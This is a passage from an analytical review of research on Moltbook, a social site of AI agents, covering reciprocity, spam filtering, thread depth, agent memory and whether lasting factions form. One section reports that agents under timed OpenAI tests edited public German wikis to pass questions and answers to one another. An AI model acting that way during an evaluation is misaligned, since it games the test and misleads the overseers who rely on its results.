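Price and colleagues counted these visits and still found that only 0.5 per cent of pairs were mutual. The main reason is probably that they had only a small part of the site's comments. They collected 3,040 comments for 30 January, while Holtz collected about 57,600 for the same day. Over their twelve days they collected 192,410 comments, about 5 per cent of the 3.88 million that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected for the same dates in *Behind the Prompt*.

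Incomplete data lower reciprocity because a mutual tie needs two arrows and a crawler may miss either. Suppose each arrow rests on one comment and the crawler saves a share *q* of the arrows at random. Of *m* mutual pairs, only *q*²*m* keep both arrows. If *n* pairs have had contact, the full network has *n* + *m* arrows, of which *q*(*n* + *m*) remain. The measured figure is then:

2*q*²*m* / *q*(*n* + *m*) = *q* × true reciprocity by arrows

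With *q* at 5 per cent, Holtz's 19.7 per cent would shrink to 1.0 per cent, almost exactly what Price and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because some arrows rest on several comments and are harder to miss, the crawler took at most 100 comments per post, and reciprocity was changing over those days. Still, the calculation shows that a gap this large can appear without any difference in how the agents behaved. Price and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

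Losing nested comments, those that answer other comments, lowers measured reciprocity more than losing comments at random. If B comments on A's post and A answers underneath, a crawler that saves only the first comment records a one-way tie. The crawler behind *Form Without Function* missed some nested comments, so the paper's 3.3 per cent is probably too low. Its 6.7 million comments are at most 63 per cent of the site's total, since another study already had 10.7 million three weeks earlier. If the losses were random, a *q* of 63 per cent would put the true reciprocity at about 5 per cent, and the crawler would have had to miss five-sixths of the arrows to reduce a true figure of 19.7 per cent to 3.3.

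### A growing site and a few very busy accounts

The site's growth probably explains much of the remaining fall. The network has 5,981 agents in Holtz's study, 22,021 in Li, Ma and colleagues' study, and about 120,900 in *Form Without Function*. The number of arrows per agent changed much less, at 11.7, 9.5 and 9.5. Agents therefore had about as many contacts as before, in a population twenty times as large. Many of those contacts had also left the site and could not reply.

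The number of mutual pairs rose from 6,899 in Holtz's data to about 13,500 in Li, Ma and colleagues' data and 18,855 in *Form Without Function*. All three networks are cumulative, so a pair that becomes mutual stays mutual. The percentage fell because one-way ties grew much faster, from about 56,000 to 1.1 million. A few hundred agents could have kept answering one another throughout these weeks while reciprocity for the whole site dropped from 20 per cent to 3.

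Accounts that reply to almost everyone add many of the one-way ties. The busiest account in Li, Ma and colleagues' data had 16,879 incoming and outgoing arrows. Even if all of them were outgoing and unanswered, removing the account would raise reciprocity only from 12.9 to 14.0 per cent. But 60 accounts that busy would together have about a million arrows, nearly as many as the whole network in *Form Without Function*.

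Such accounts can also create mutual ties. If an account has commented on everyone's posts, any agent that comments on one of its posts becomes a mutual partner. Removing these accounts could therefore raise or lower reciprocity, depending on how often other agents answered them.

### How much reciprocity would chance produce?

If the same number of arrows were placed at random, the chance that an arrow from A to B was matched by one from B to A would equal the network's density, which is the share of all possible arrows that exist. All three studies found reciprocity well above that level. In Holtz's network it is 100 times the density of 0.2 per cent, and in Li, Ma and colleagues' it is about 300 times the density of 0.043 per cent. Even the 0.95 per cent that Price and colleagues found is 17 times their network's density of 0.055 per cent.

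Reciprocity exceeds density by much less over a single day. In the daily networks of Price and colleagues, reciprocity was 0.71 per cent on 30 January, when density was 0.54 per cent. On 3 February it was 0.05 per cent, below the density of 0.13 per cent, and on 6 February it was 1.42 per cent, about eleven times the density. The daily networks are missing the same comments as the full one, and they also leave out pairs whose visits fell on different days.

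Density is a poor standard, though, because it treats all agents as equally active. According to Price and colleagues, eudaemon\_0 received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401, in a network of 14,067. If it had chosen those 401 at random, about 12 of them (423 × 401 / 14,067) would also have commented on its posts. By comparison, placing all 109,032 arrows at random would produce only about 30 mutual pairs in the entire network.

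Uneven activity can also lower the chance level. Only 4,032 of the 15,083 accounts in this network could have had a mutual tie, because both agents in a mutual tie must have posted and commented. It is therefore hard to guess whether the right chance level for this network is above or below 30 pairs.

A fairer comparison keeps each agent's number of incoming and outgoing arrows and randomises the rest:

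1. Pick two arrows at random, say A to B and C to D.
2. Swap their targets, so that A now points to D and C to B, unless this creates a duplicate arrow or an arrow from an agent to itself.
3. Repeat until the network is thoroughly mixed, then measure its reciprocity.
4. Do this many times and compare the real figure with the range of results.

*An optimal test for strategic interaction in social and economic network formation* (2020) describes a stricter version, which also fixes the number of links between groups. On Moltbook the groups could be submolts, since two agents that post in the same small submolt are likely to come across each other anyway. The swaps would also need to stay within a day or so. Otherwise they could link an agent that left in January to one that arrived in March, making chance reciprocity look too low. Even a clear result would show only that activity and grouping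 do not explain the mutual ties, not that the agents had formed relationships.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison. Hou and Ji collected a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed ties on 2 February, then rewired it while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing ties the same. They counted triads, the possible patterns of ties among three agents, in both the original and the rewired networks. Triads with no ties were more common in the original, and nearly all other triads were rarer, including those with mutual ties. Hou and Ji conclude that reciprocity on Moltbook is suppressed.

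This result may come from Hou and Ji's sampling. Rewiring does not change the number of arrows, so if most connected patterns become rarer, those with many arrows should become more common to make up for it. But they counted triads among only 5,000 randomly chosen agents. If those agents happened to have fewer ties with one another in the real network than in the rewired ones, almost every connected pattern would look scarce.

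The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 12.9 per cent reciprocity that Li, Ma and colleagues found. They drew arrows by the same rule in a network of similar size, whose data ended two days later. If reciprocity in Hou and Ji's network was about the same, it could be below chance only if differences in activity raised the chance level from 0.05 per cent to more than 13 per cent, which seems unlikely. Counting mutual pairs in the full network before and after rewiring would show whether reciprocity was below chance.

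### Which human figure is comparable?

The lowest of the usual human baselines, 22 per cent, comes from a 2010 study of Twitter, cited in *Form Without Function*, that counts follows rather than replies. A follow is a single click that stays in place, whereas a reply answers a particular message, so there is no reason to expect the two to have similar reciprocity. It is also uncertain whether the figure is a share of arrows or of pairs. *A Scalable Null Model for Directed Graphs Matching All Degree Distributions* (2012) treats it as a share of arrows, but if it is a share of pairs, the equivalent for arrows is 36 per cent.

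Agents' reciprocity is much closer to people's when follows are compared with follows. Chirper's agents returned follows about as often as people do, so an agent-only site can resemble a human one in this respect even if it differs greatly by another measure.

The higher baselines are also hard to use. *Form Without Function* gives 30 to 60 per cent for interactions on Reddit, citing a 2018 study, but does not say whether this counts arrows or pairs, or how long a period it covers. Holtz cites 30 to 70 per cent for "some human online social networks", without saying which kinds of tie they count. The length and completeness of the record can each change reciprocity severalfold, as they do on Moltbook, so a percentage without these details is a weak standard.

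Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) make the soundest comparison, in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*. They compared comments on Moltbook from 28 January to 31 July 2026 with comments on Reddit from 23 January to 26 July 2008, when Reddit users had just become able to create communities. The two periods are about the same length and fall at a similar stage in each site's life. Like Hou and Ji, they looked at patterns among three accounts. Reciprocal patterns and chains were substantially more common on Reddit, while one-way patterns dominated on Moltbook.

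Commenting accounts were more active on Moltbook than on Reddit, so greater activity on Reddit does not explain Moltbook's lower reciprocity. The two datasets have similar numbers of commenting accounts, 45,507 on Moltbook and 50,448 on Reddit, but those on Moltbook wrote an average of 390 comments each, against 62 on Reddit. Moltbook's accounts were also slightly more likely to both post and comment, at 23 per cent compared with 20 per cent on Reddit. However, Moltbook had nearly twice as many accounts that posted, which spreads the comments across more accounts, and a few prolific accounts may have written most of them.

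Missing data could explain part of the difference. The Reddit data come from a historical archive of the whole site, but Di Ciocco and colleagues collected the Moltbook data through Moltbook's API, which had returned incomplete threads to earlier researchers. If their threads were also incomplete, Moltbook would look less reciprocal than it was.

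## Eight months of Moltbook, to October 2026

Most studies of Moltbook end within six weeks of its launch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) at first covered only 12 days. In October, De Marzo and Garcia, with Marin as a third author, extended the record to 6 October. It now has 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 agents, counting every agent that posted or commented at least once. These totals include spam.

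The crawler caught nearly all posts in the first weeks but only about 85 per cent from June onward, and it collected only some of the comments on the oldest posts. Moltbook's API also returns at most 100 comments per request, so the longest threads may be missing comments. The results on thread shape therefore cover only posts with fewer than 100 comments. The excluded posts make up 0.5 per cent of all posts but have about 62 per cent of all comments.

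### A much smaller site

Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 and then fell more than tenfold. Two-thirds of all the agents in the record were active in the peak week, which must have come after 8 February because the first version of the study had found only 46,690 active agents by then. Agents wrote about 40,000 posts a day in early February and about 10,000 by early October. Weaker coverage explains little of this fall, since correcting for the missing 15 per cent would only raise the October figure to about 11,800.

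Di Ciocco and colleagues found a similar course in a separate dataset that ends on 31 July. After a burst in the second week, comments settled at a lower level while posts kept declining. Most agents did not stay long. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped them into five-day brackets by the time between their first and last posts. Tens of thousands lasted less than two weeks, but the brackets for three months or more held only hundreds each. On Reddit in 2008, the brackets were similar in size to one another, apart from a peak at under five days.

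Few new agents seem to have replaced those that left. Di Ciocco and colleagues counted 183,565 agents up to the end of July, only 1,344 fewer than De Marzo and Garcia counted up to October. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) already reports 181,585 over nearly five months. The three crawls may have missed different accounts, so the differences between their totals are not exact counts of new agents.

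The decline also has some effects that favor factions. Fewer than 12,400 agents were active in a week and made about 70,000 posts, so they averaged more than five posts each. An agent that picks authors at random is also ten times as likely to meet the same one again among 12,400 as among 124,000.

### The spam filter

De Marzo and Garcia noticed that some posts had suspiciously round numbers of comments, such as 505, 1,005 or 2,005. A few automated accounts had flooded these posts with repetitive text. To find others like them, the researchers applied two tests to every post with at least five stored comments:

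- Fewer than half of the comments have unique text.
- The number of different authors is less than a fifth of the number of comments.

The filter removed 33,578 posts, or 0.8 per cent of all posts. They held roughly 10 million comments, an average of nearly 300 each. That is about half of all stored comments, and removing them lowers the average from 4.7 comments per post to about 2.3. Mean depth and the share of comments with a reply could therefore differ greatly depending on whether the filter is applied.

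The second test could also remove real conversations. If two agents exchange 11 comments under a post, the ratio of authors to comments is 18 per cent and the thread fails. So does any thread whose participants average more than five comments each. De Marzo and Garcia do not say whether a post had to fail both tests to be removed. If failing one was enough, the filter removed both spam and the kind of long exchange that would be the best evidence of lasting contact.

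The filter skips posts with fewer than five comments, so other spam stays in the data, such as automated posts that claim cryptocurrency and get no replies.

### Posts without comments

Of the 4,156,400 posts that remain after filtering, 1,832,362 (44.1 per cent) had at least one comment and 55.9 per cent had none. Putting back the flooded posts that the filter removed lowers the share without comments only slightly, to 55.5 per cent.

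Holtz found that nearly every post got a comment, but this did not last beyond the launch. Most of the change had happened by March. *Form Without Function* found that 59.6 per cent of posts up to 9 March had no comments. Subtracting its posts from the eight-month total suggests that about 54 per cent of later posts had none, although the two crawls are not identical.

These posts would probably not have received replies later. De Marzo and Garcia followed 757,146 posts for at least three days and found that, after one day, the average post already had 98.3 per cent of the comments it would have after three.

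### Flat threads and deeper ones

Earlier studies described flat threads, but only 13.2 per cent of threads with 25 to 99 comments were flat. The median maximum depth of threads this size was 3, deep enough for a commenter to have answered a reply.

Yet De Marzo and Garcia also write that "most comment trees are flat", and 69.5 per cent were flat in their first 12 days of data. Both results can be right because most threads are very short. A thread with one comment is always flat, and a thread with two is flat unless the second replies to the first. In the later data, about half or more of the commented posts had four comments or fewer.

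A simple calculation shows how much size matters. Suppose each comment after the first has a 6 per cent chance of answering another comment, close to the share that earlier studies found up to 17 February. The chance that a thread of *n* comments is flat is then:

0.94^(*n* − 1)

This gives a 94 per cent chance that a thread with two comments is flat, and a 13 per cent chance for one with 34. A long thread would seldom be flat even if its agents were no more inclined to reply than those in a short one.

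The median depth of 3 is harder to explain this way. In Eziz's first-week data, the average second-level comment received 0.008 replies. At that rate, a thread would need about 86 second-level comments for an even chance of reaching the third level, and no thread in this range could have many more than that. Yet at least half of these threads reached it. Either exchanges of more than one reply became more common after the first week, or large threads had always differed from the average thread.

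The pooled figure cannot show whether the change began with Moltbook's March redesign of its instructions. A single chain of three comments, possibly by three different agents, is enough to produce a maximum depth of 3.

Larger threads were much wider but only slightly deeper. Depth increased roughly as *n*^0.1, where *n* is the number of comments, and width, the largest number of comments at any one level, as *n*^1.1. A thread with four times as many comments was about 15 per cent deeper and 4.6 times as wide. Popular posts attracted more agents, but the agents' exchanges were not much longer.

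### Do the agents behave like people?

De Marzo and Garcia argue that agents, as a population, show many of the regularities found in human online communities. A few posts and submolts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades much as it does on Twitter. They attribute this to agents following majorities and favouring content that is already popular, as agents have done in controlled experiments. They also think people are unlikely to have directed so many individual interactions by hand.

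The longer record supports some of their original findings but not others:

| Pattern | January 27 to February 8 | To October 6, without flooded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post, among the busiest posts | Power law, exponent 1.72 | Lognormal |
| Posts per submolt | Power law, exponent 1.68 | Still heavy-tailed |
| Subscribers per submolt | Power law, exponent 2.00 | Still heavy-tailed |
| Growth of a thread with age | Slows roughly as 1/*t* | The same |
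| Upvotes against number of comments | Exponent 0.78 | Exponent 0.79 |
| Thread depth, adjusted for size | One peak | Two peaks |

Power law and lognormal distributions are both heavy-tailed, meaning that a few values are far above the rest. In a power law with an exponent of 1.72, each time the number of comments doubles, about 39 per cent fewer posts reach it, however large the threads already are. In a lognormal, that percentage rises with each doubling. The change from a power law to a lognormal matters because De Marzo and Garcia had concluded from the power law that the average thread would keep growing with the site, as ever larger threads came to dominate the average. A lognormal has a fixed average, so that conclusion no longer follows.

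#### Uneven activity without exchange

The number of comments per post can be heavy-tailed even if no two agents ever talk to each other. Suppose each agent visits only once, either to write a post or to comment on an existing one, and is more likely to choose a post that already has more comments. A few posts will collect a very large number of comments, but no comment will get a reply and no tie will be mutual.

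As Holtz noted, such patterns also fit "attention-driven replying". *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) similarly suggests that hubs, the few accounts with very many ties, may come from basic rules of interaction rather than anything specifically human. Users in its data wrote a median of one comment and a mean of 38.6. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) later derived a heavy-tailed pattern on a public wiki from a model in which agents only copy what they can see.

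Differences between accounts are another possible source. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) attributes the uneven number of posts per agent to a mix of automated accounts that posted once and agents that kept posting on a schedule. It also found that agents posted at a nearly constant rate around the clock, about 1,411 posts an hour. People's activity, by contrast, rises and falls with the time of day.

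#### What the 1/t pattern measures

To measure how interest fades, De Marzo and Garcia compared the number of comments on a post, *N*(*t*), with the number half an hour earlier:

*γ*(*t*) = average of *N*(*t*) / *N*(*t* − 30 minutes), minus 1

De Marzo and Garcia found that *γ*, the growth in a post's comments relative to the number it already has, falls roughly as 1/*t*. Asur and colleagues reported the same pattern for Twitter in 2011. De Marzo and Garcia take this to mean that a ten-hour-old post gets comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But *γ* falls even when comments arrive at a constant rate, because the number of existing comments keeps growing.

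If a post gets one comment every minute forever, it goes from 60 comments to 90 in the half hour after its first hour, a rise of 50 per cent, and from 600 to 630 in the half hour after its tenth hour, a rise of 5 per cent. *γ* falls to a tenth of its earlier value even though interest has not faded. Interest on Moltbook did fade, since few comments came after the first day, but a 1/*t* curve does not show this. The fact that agents and people share the curve is also weak evidence that they lose interest for the same reasons.

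#### The shape of threads

The original comparison of thread shapes has a similar weakness. De Marzo and Garcia found that deep threads tend to be narrow and wide ones shallow, with depth multiplied by width roughly equal to the number of comments. They noted that human discussions show the same trade-off, and likened it to a critical branching process, in which each message draws one reply on average. But much of the match was guaranteed, because 69.5 per cent of threads were flat. A flat thread has a depth of 1 and a width equal to its number of comments, so it always fits the rule exactly.

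In a critical branching process, depth and width both grow roughly as the square root of the number of comments, so a thread four times as large would be about twice as deep. The larger threads in the eight-month data don't fit this model, because they were only 15 per cent deeper with four times as many comments.

#### Upvotes and disagreement

De Marzo and Garcia themselves point to voting as the clearest difference from people. A Moltbook post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas Medvedev and colleagues found that upvotes on Reddit grew roughly in proportion to comments. De Marzo and Garcia tested four explanations:

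- Large threads might attract more downvotes. In fact, subtracting downvotes left the exponent at 0.79.
- Agents might vote for well-known authors rather than for discussions. Authors with more karma (the site's score for approval) did get more upvotes, but the gap remained among authors of similar standing.
- Upvotes might stop arriving before comments do. After a day, however, the average post had nearly all of its three-day total of both.
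- Arguments might draw replies without approval. Threads with more disagreement than agreement came slightly closer to the human pattern, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

None of the four covers repeated comments. If an agent can upvote a post only once but comment on it many times, a thread can grow without gaining new voters. People can also comment repeatedly, but Eziz found re-entry was about twice as common on Moltbook as on Reddit, at least before matching threads. Comparing upvotes with the number of different commenters would test this.

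Downvotes made up just 0.31 per cent of 13.5 million votes, while *Form Without Function* puts the usual share on Reddit at 10 to 20 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent of commented posts had any downvotes. The rarity of downvotes is some evidence against two hostile camps, which could easily have downvoted each other's posts. It doesn't rule them out, because agents may have been as reluctant to downvote opponents as to downvote anyone else.

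Open disagreement was also uncommon in the comments. Among about 1.5 million posts with complete threads and at least one upvote, 63.8 per cent had no comment containing a word from De Marzo and Garcia's disagreement list. The share of comments with such a word tended to be higher in larger threads, but this may reflect thread size rather than more heated discussion. Even if every comment has the same chance of including a listed word, a thread with one comment will usually have none, while a thread with 50 will probably have at least one.

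### Activity and organisation

Di Ciocco and colleagues argue that Moltbook's agents produced much more social activity than social organisation. Their evidence comes partly from how agents moved between submolts. They linked two submolts if more agents commented in both than chance would predict, and sorted the linked submolts into clusters. They then compared the topics within each cluster, using the titles of up to 200 posts per submolt.

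On Reddit, communities in the same cluster had an average similarity of 0.609, compared with 0.344 when the researchers shuffled their topics. On Moltbook the figures were 0.426 and 0.347. The submolts that agents visited together therefore had only slightly more in common than submolts picked at random.

This happened although agents concentrated their comments in even fewer communities than Reddit users did, after adjusting for how much each account commented. That concentration could bring the same agents together repeatedly, which a faction needs. But the weak link with topic suggests that something other than a shared interest often led them there, such as a common script, a common owner or a submolt's prominence. The cluster analysis also leaves out m/general, so it can't show whether groups formed there.

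The differences between submolts' topics shrank towards the end of July, and their posts drifted away from the subjects in their names. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* found that individual agents' output also became less varied and slightly more like that of other agents. Groups with clear interests would tend to make submolts more distinct, so the convergence is some evidence against groups based on topic. It is weaker evidence against personal alliances, because their members might discuss the same things as everyone else.

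### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, after activity had fallen from its February burst. It also hired the people behind the site, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Existing users could continue using Moltbook, though apparently only temporarily, according to an internal memo obtained by Axios and described in The Verge's *Meta moltbook acquisition ai agents* (2026).

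Moltbook was still open and owned by Meta in late 2026. In early June it listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 had a verified human owner. De Marzo and Garcia saw 184,909 agents post or comment at least once, about 6 per cent of the June total. By October, fewer than a tenth of those active agents appeared in a typical week.

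## Memory, influence and lasting groups: what the 2026 tests found

The agents still on Moltbook can form a lasting group only if something carries over from one visit to the next. Researchers disagree about whether anything does. *Form Without Function* describes the agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, where a session is one continuous conversation between an agent and its language model. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) say in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that the agents have memory.

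### What an agent remembers

Agents on OpenClaw do have a memory, but it consists of text files. The language model keeps nothing between calls. OpenClaw saves notes on the operator's machine and puts some of them in the model's prompt. OpenClaw (2026) had documented these files by 12 January, two weeks before Moltbook opened. A copy of OpenClaw's *Memory* from March describes two kinds:

- **Daily notes** are a log of what the agent did. At the start of a session, the agent reads the notes for that day and the day before.
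- **A long-term file** holds decisions, preferences and lasting facts. It loads only in the agent's main private session, never in group chats.

According to Claw Times, an unofficial guide, OpenClaw also rebuilds the prompt at each run from files such as the one describing the agent's identity.

If an agent records a Monday argument with another agent in its daily notes, a session that starts on Tuesday will include the note. A session that starts on Thursday will include it only if the agent searches its old notes or has copied the argument into its long-term file. Moltbook's January routine told agents to record the time of their last check, but not whom they had met. According to the November version of OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the default heartbeat does no memory upkeep.

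By November, OpenClaw also had a background process called dreaming that moves useful material from the daily notes to the long-term file. It accepts only material from the owner or the agent and leaves out untrusted text, which probably includes other agents' posts. An OpenClaw agent can therefore remember an ally for months, but probably only if it writes its own note about that ally.

Scott Alexander's *Best Of Moltbook*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a popular post by an agent that had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting its first. The agent blamed context compression, in which the software shortens an earlier conversation to fit the model's limits.

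### Do votes and comments change what agents write?

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether contact changed agents' behaviour, using 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments up to 8 February. They had removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. They compared texts by meaning, as Hashemi and Macy did on Chirper.

To see whether agents learned from votes, they divided each agent's posts into runs of ten. In each run they picked the three posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts had moved toward the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones:

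net progress = [*d*(next, low) − *d*(current, low)] − [*d*(next, high) − *d*(current, high)]

Here *d* is the distance between the average meanings of two sets of posts. If the distance to the low-scoring posts rises from 0.30 to 0.35, and the distance to the high-scoring posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, net progress is 0.10. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the scores within each run and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results both centred on zero and almost coincided. Comparing phrasing instead of meaning gave the same result.

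This test could miss a real effect, because many posts had too few votes to rank. In the larger dataset behind *Form Without Function*, 53.9 per cent of posts had no upvotes. If seven of an agent's ten posts are tied at a score of zero, choosing three of them as the lowest is arbitrary.

Feng and colleagues conclude that approval makes agents post more. Among about 45,000 agents with at least one upvoted post, the more popular ones tended to write most of their posts after their most upvoted one. Timing could also explain this pattern. If posts drew more votes in the site's first days than later, many agents' most upvoted post would come early, and most of their other posts would follow it even if votes had no effect.

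Li, Li and Zhou next tested whether commenting on a post drew an agent toward that post's content. If it did, the 20 posts the agent wrote after commenting should resemble the post more than the 20 it wrote before. They ran the same comparison for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Both sets of results again centred on zero.

Averaging over 20 posts would hide a brief effect. If only the agent's next post became more similar, by 0.2, the average would rise by 0.01. An effect that brief is plausible when the daily notes load for only two days. If both sets of 20 posts must be complete, the test also leaves out ordinary agents, since the average author in the data wrote 7.5 posts.

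Both tests average over the whole site, so they could miss a small group whose members drew closer to one another. Li, Li and Zhou also found that agents with at least ten posts moved neither toward the site's average content nor away from it. That comparison could miss such a group too, because members moving toward each other could be moving either toward the site's average or away from it.

### Did the same agents stay central?

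To find out whether Moltbook had lasting leaders, Li, Li and Zhou built a separate reply network for each day. They ranked the agents by PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if it gets replies from other high-scoring agents. They found the largest gap between neighbouring scores and called every agent above it a supernode. No day had more than nine supernodes, and the agents in that group changed from day to day.

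Li, Li and Zhou do not report how many supernodes reappeared, and their method can exaggerate the turnover. Suppose the top four scores one day are 10, 9, 8 and 4. The largest gap is below the third agent, so the top three agents are supernodes. If only the leader's score changes the next day, rising to 14, the largest gap is then below the leader, and the second and third agents are no longer supernodes.

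No agent dominated the site. The agent that received the most comments, eudaemon\_0, got 4,462, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the total. This does not rule out factions, because the leader of a small faction needs to be central only among its own followers, and a faction of equals has no leader.

Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one of those received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. The other 30 may have received no comments only because few agents noticed them. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook*, written after the site's first weekend, reports that agents did refer respectfully to a few well-known accounts: Dominus, Pith and eudaemon\_0.

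### Evidence that agents respond to what they read

An agent can be influenced by a post only if it takes in what the post is about. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, tested whether agents do this, using data from 27 January to 29 March and excluding posts that only carried out cryptocurrency transactions (62.8 per cent of the total). Comments had an average similarity of 0.182 to the posts they appeared under, compared with 0.117 for comments and posts paired at random. With 50,000 pairs in each group, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

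The difference might arise because comments suited the submolt rather than the particular post, since random pairs would often combine different submolts. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because most submolts covered a wide mix of topics.

The Passau team concluded the opposite because comments shared few words with the posts they answered. But the team measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, as Holtz did, and that score is nearly always low for a short comment on a long post. If a post has 100 different words and a comment has 20, five of them shared, the overlap is 5/115, or about 4 per cent, even though a quarter of the comment's words also appear in the post. The team's own topic labels fit Ayan's result better. For each of the three largest topics (identity, technology and abstract viewpoints), 61 to 62 per cent of comments had the same label as the post. Each topic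 covered about a fifth of all content, so random pairs would match far less often.

#### Copying without memory

Agents can also pick up habits from one another without remembering anything. De Marzo and colleagues studied agents that OpenAI was testing with timed questions in May and June 2026. The agents found they could edit a few small German wikis and used them to pass on questions and answers. Each agent existed for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards.

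The wikis' records show which text was visible to an agent before it wrote. De Marzo and colleagues picked 17 cases in which agents used two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If a share *ρ* of the instances already on a page had form A, the chance that the next agent would use A was close to:

*P*(A) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*ρ*

Here *a* is the chance that an agent writes A when the page contains only the other form, and *b* is the chance that it writes the other form when the page contains only A. For terms coined on the wiki, *a* and *b* added up to about 0.09. If *a* and *b* were equal and 80 per cent of the instances on a page were "R4", the chance that the next agent would write "R4" would be 0.045 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 77 per cent.

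When one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent edits elsewhere, agents used the page's form 72 per cent of the time, so conventions came to differ between pages. Some of this agreement may have come from the test itself, because agents on the same page usually had the same task. For example, "OECD" became common in account names, but the OECD was also a source of test questions.

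These findings are compatible with those from Moltbook because the wiki study measured what agents wrote on a page they could see, while Li, Li and Zhou measured what agents posted elsewhere over the following days. Copying could help a group pass its vocabulary to newcomers, but it would not make them loyal. An agent that copies whatever it reads would adopt a rival group's vocabulary as soon as it opened one of that group's threads.

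#### An agent that kept an idea

Astral Codex Ten describes one agent that had a longer effect on another. AI-Noon, whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, often commented in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon\_0 adopted the concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from AI-Noon and made it central to its own posts. Alexander knew of no other agent that had done anything similar.

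Eudaemon\_0 wrote that it had learned more about *ikhlas* in a private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander suspects they used a messaging app made by eudaemon\_0's operator, and that the app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in eudaemon\_0's prompt. If he is right, the idea lasted because an operator had given the agent a better memory. That would also fit the weak effects in Li, Li and Zhou's tests, since most agents had no such tool.

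### Repeated contact and mutual ties

Agents had enough contacts for factions to form. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of a university karate club with 34 members and 78 ties between them, or 4.6 per member. The club split in two after its instructor and president quarrelled over the price of lessons. Zachary's model used the ties to correctly assign all but one member to a side. Holtz's network from Moltbook's first days has 63,246 ties among 5,981 agents, or 21 per agent.

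A few very busy accounts raise that average, but even the median agent received replies from six others. The networks differed more in how thinly ties were spread. About 14 per cent of possible pairs in the karate club had a tie, compared with 0.35 per cent on Moltbook. Club members were bound to keep meeting the same people, whereas an agent's next contact could be any of thousands.

Holtz's clustering figures suggest that agents' contacts overlapped mainly through the busy accounts. Averaged across agents, 47 per cent of the possible pairs among an agent's contacts were connected, but the share was only 4.3 per cent when Holtz pooled the pairs from all agents. Such a gap can arise when agents with few contacts have mostly met the same busy accounts, which have also met each other, while the busy accounts' many other contacts have not met one another.

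A tie in the club also stood for regular contact, while a single comment is enough to form one on Moltbook. The daily networks in Li, Li and Zhou's appendix give some idea of how often agents repeated contact. On 30 and 31 January and on 2 and 8 February, there were about 1.5 comments for each arrow, so an agent that commented on another's content usually did so only once that day. The number reached 4.9 on 5 February, the day of the comment flood. These are daily figures, so they do not show how many agents sought each other out again the next day.

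Low reciprocity makes a faction of equals less likely, and a small network study from May found almost no groups with two-way contact. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Its figures for density and average ties imply a network of about 380 agents. The study divided the network into strongly connected components, sets in which every agent can reach every other by following the direction of the ties. Any two agents that reply to each other belong to the same component.

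Ting and colleagues found 366 components, almost one per agent. The largest had at most about 33 members, allowing for rounding. This is weak evidence about the whole site, because they collected fewer than the 10,000 posts they had hoped for, and the comments they missed could have linked many of these agents.

### Are there groups set apart from the rest?

Software can divide almost any network into communities, so the number it finds says little. Holtz found 14, with a modularity of 0.303. Modularity measures how cleanly a network divides:

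modularity = share of ties inside communities − share expected by chance

If the 14 communities had equal numbers of ties, 7 per cent of ties would fall within communities by chance. A modularity of 0.303 would then mean that 37 per cent of ties fell within communities and most ran between them.

Random networks also have a modularity above zero, because the software searches for the best division and some division always looks better than average. In 2006 the physicists Jörg Reichardt and Stefan Bornholdt estimated the best score in a random network as 0.97 × √((1 − *p*) / *pN*), where *N* is the number of members and *p* the share of possible ties that exist. The table applies this to the three networks:

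| Network | Members | Ties per member | Modularity | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club, actual split | 34 | 4.6 | About 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Holtz | 5,981 | 21 | 0.303 | 0.21 |
| Ting and colleagues | About 380 | 4 or 8 | 0.352 | 0.33 or 0.47 |

The two values for Ting and colleagues depend on whether their software counted each tie at one end or both. Their modularity is not clear evidence of real communities. Holtz's is above the random level, but the estimate of that level assumes that members have similar numbers of ties, which was far from true on Moltbook. A rewired network in which each agent kept its number of ties would be a fairer comparison. Timing could also produce communities, because agents that joined during the same few hours would mostly have met each other.

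A low modularity score does not rule out factions either. The karate club did split, yet its modularity is no higher than a random network's. Zachary knew the sides existed because he watched the members quarrel and leave. Holtz's communities average 427 agents, far too many for all the members to have dealt with one another in three and a half days.

#### Submolts as possible groups

A submolt could give a faction a place to meet. *Form Without Function* sorted posts into 13 topics and calculated the topic entropy of the 863 submolts with enough posts. Entropy is zero if all the posts are on one topic and rises as they spread over more. It was 2.0 or higher in 92.5 per cent of these submolts. The Passau team describes that group as containing nearly all topics in similar proportions. Only 12 submolts had a clear focus.

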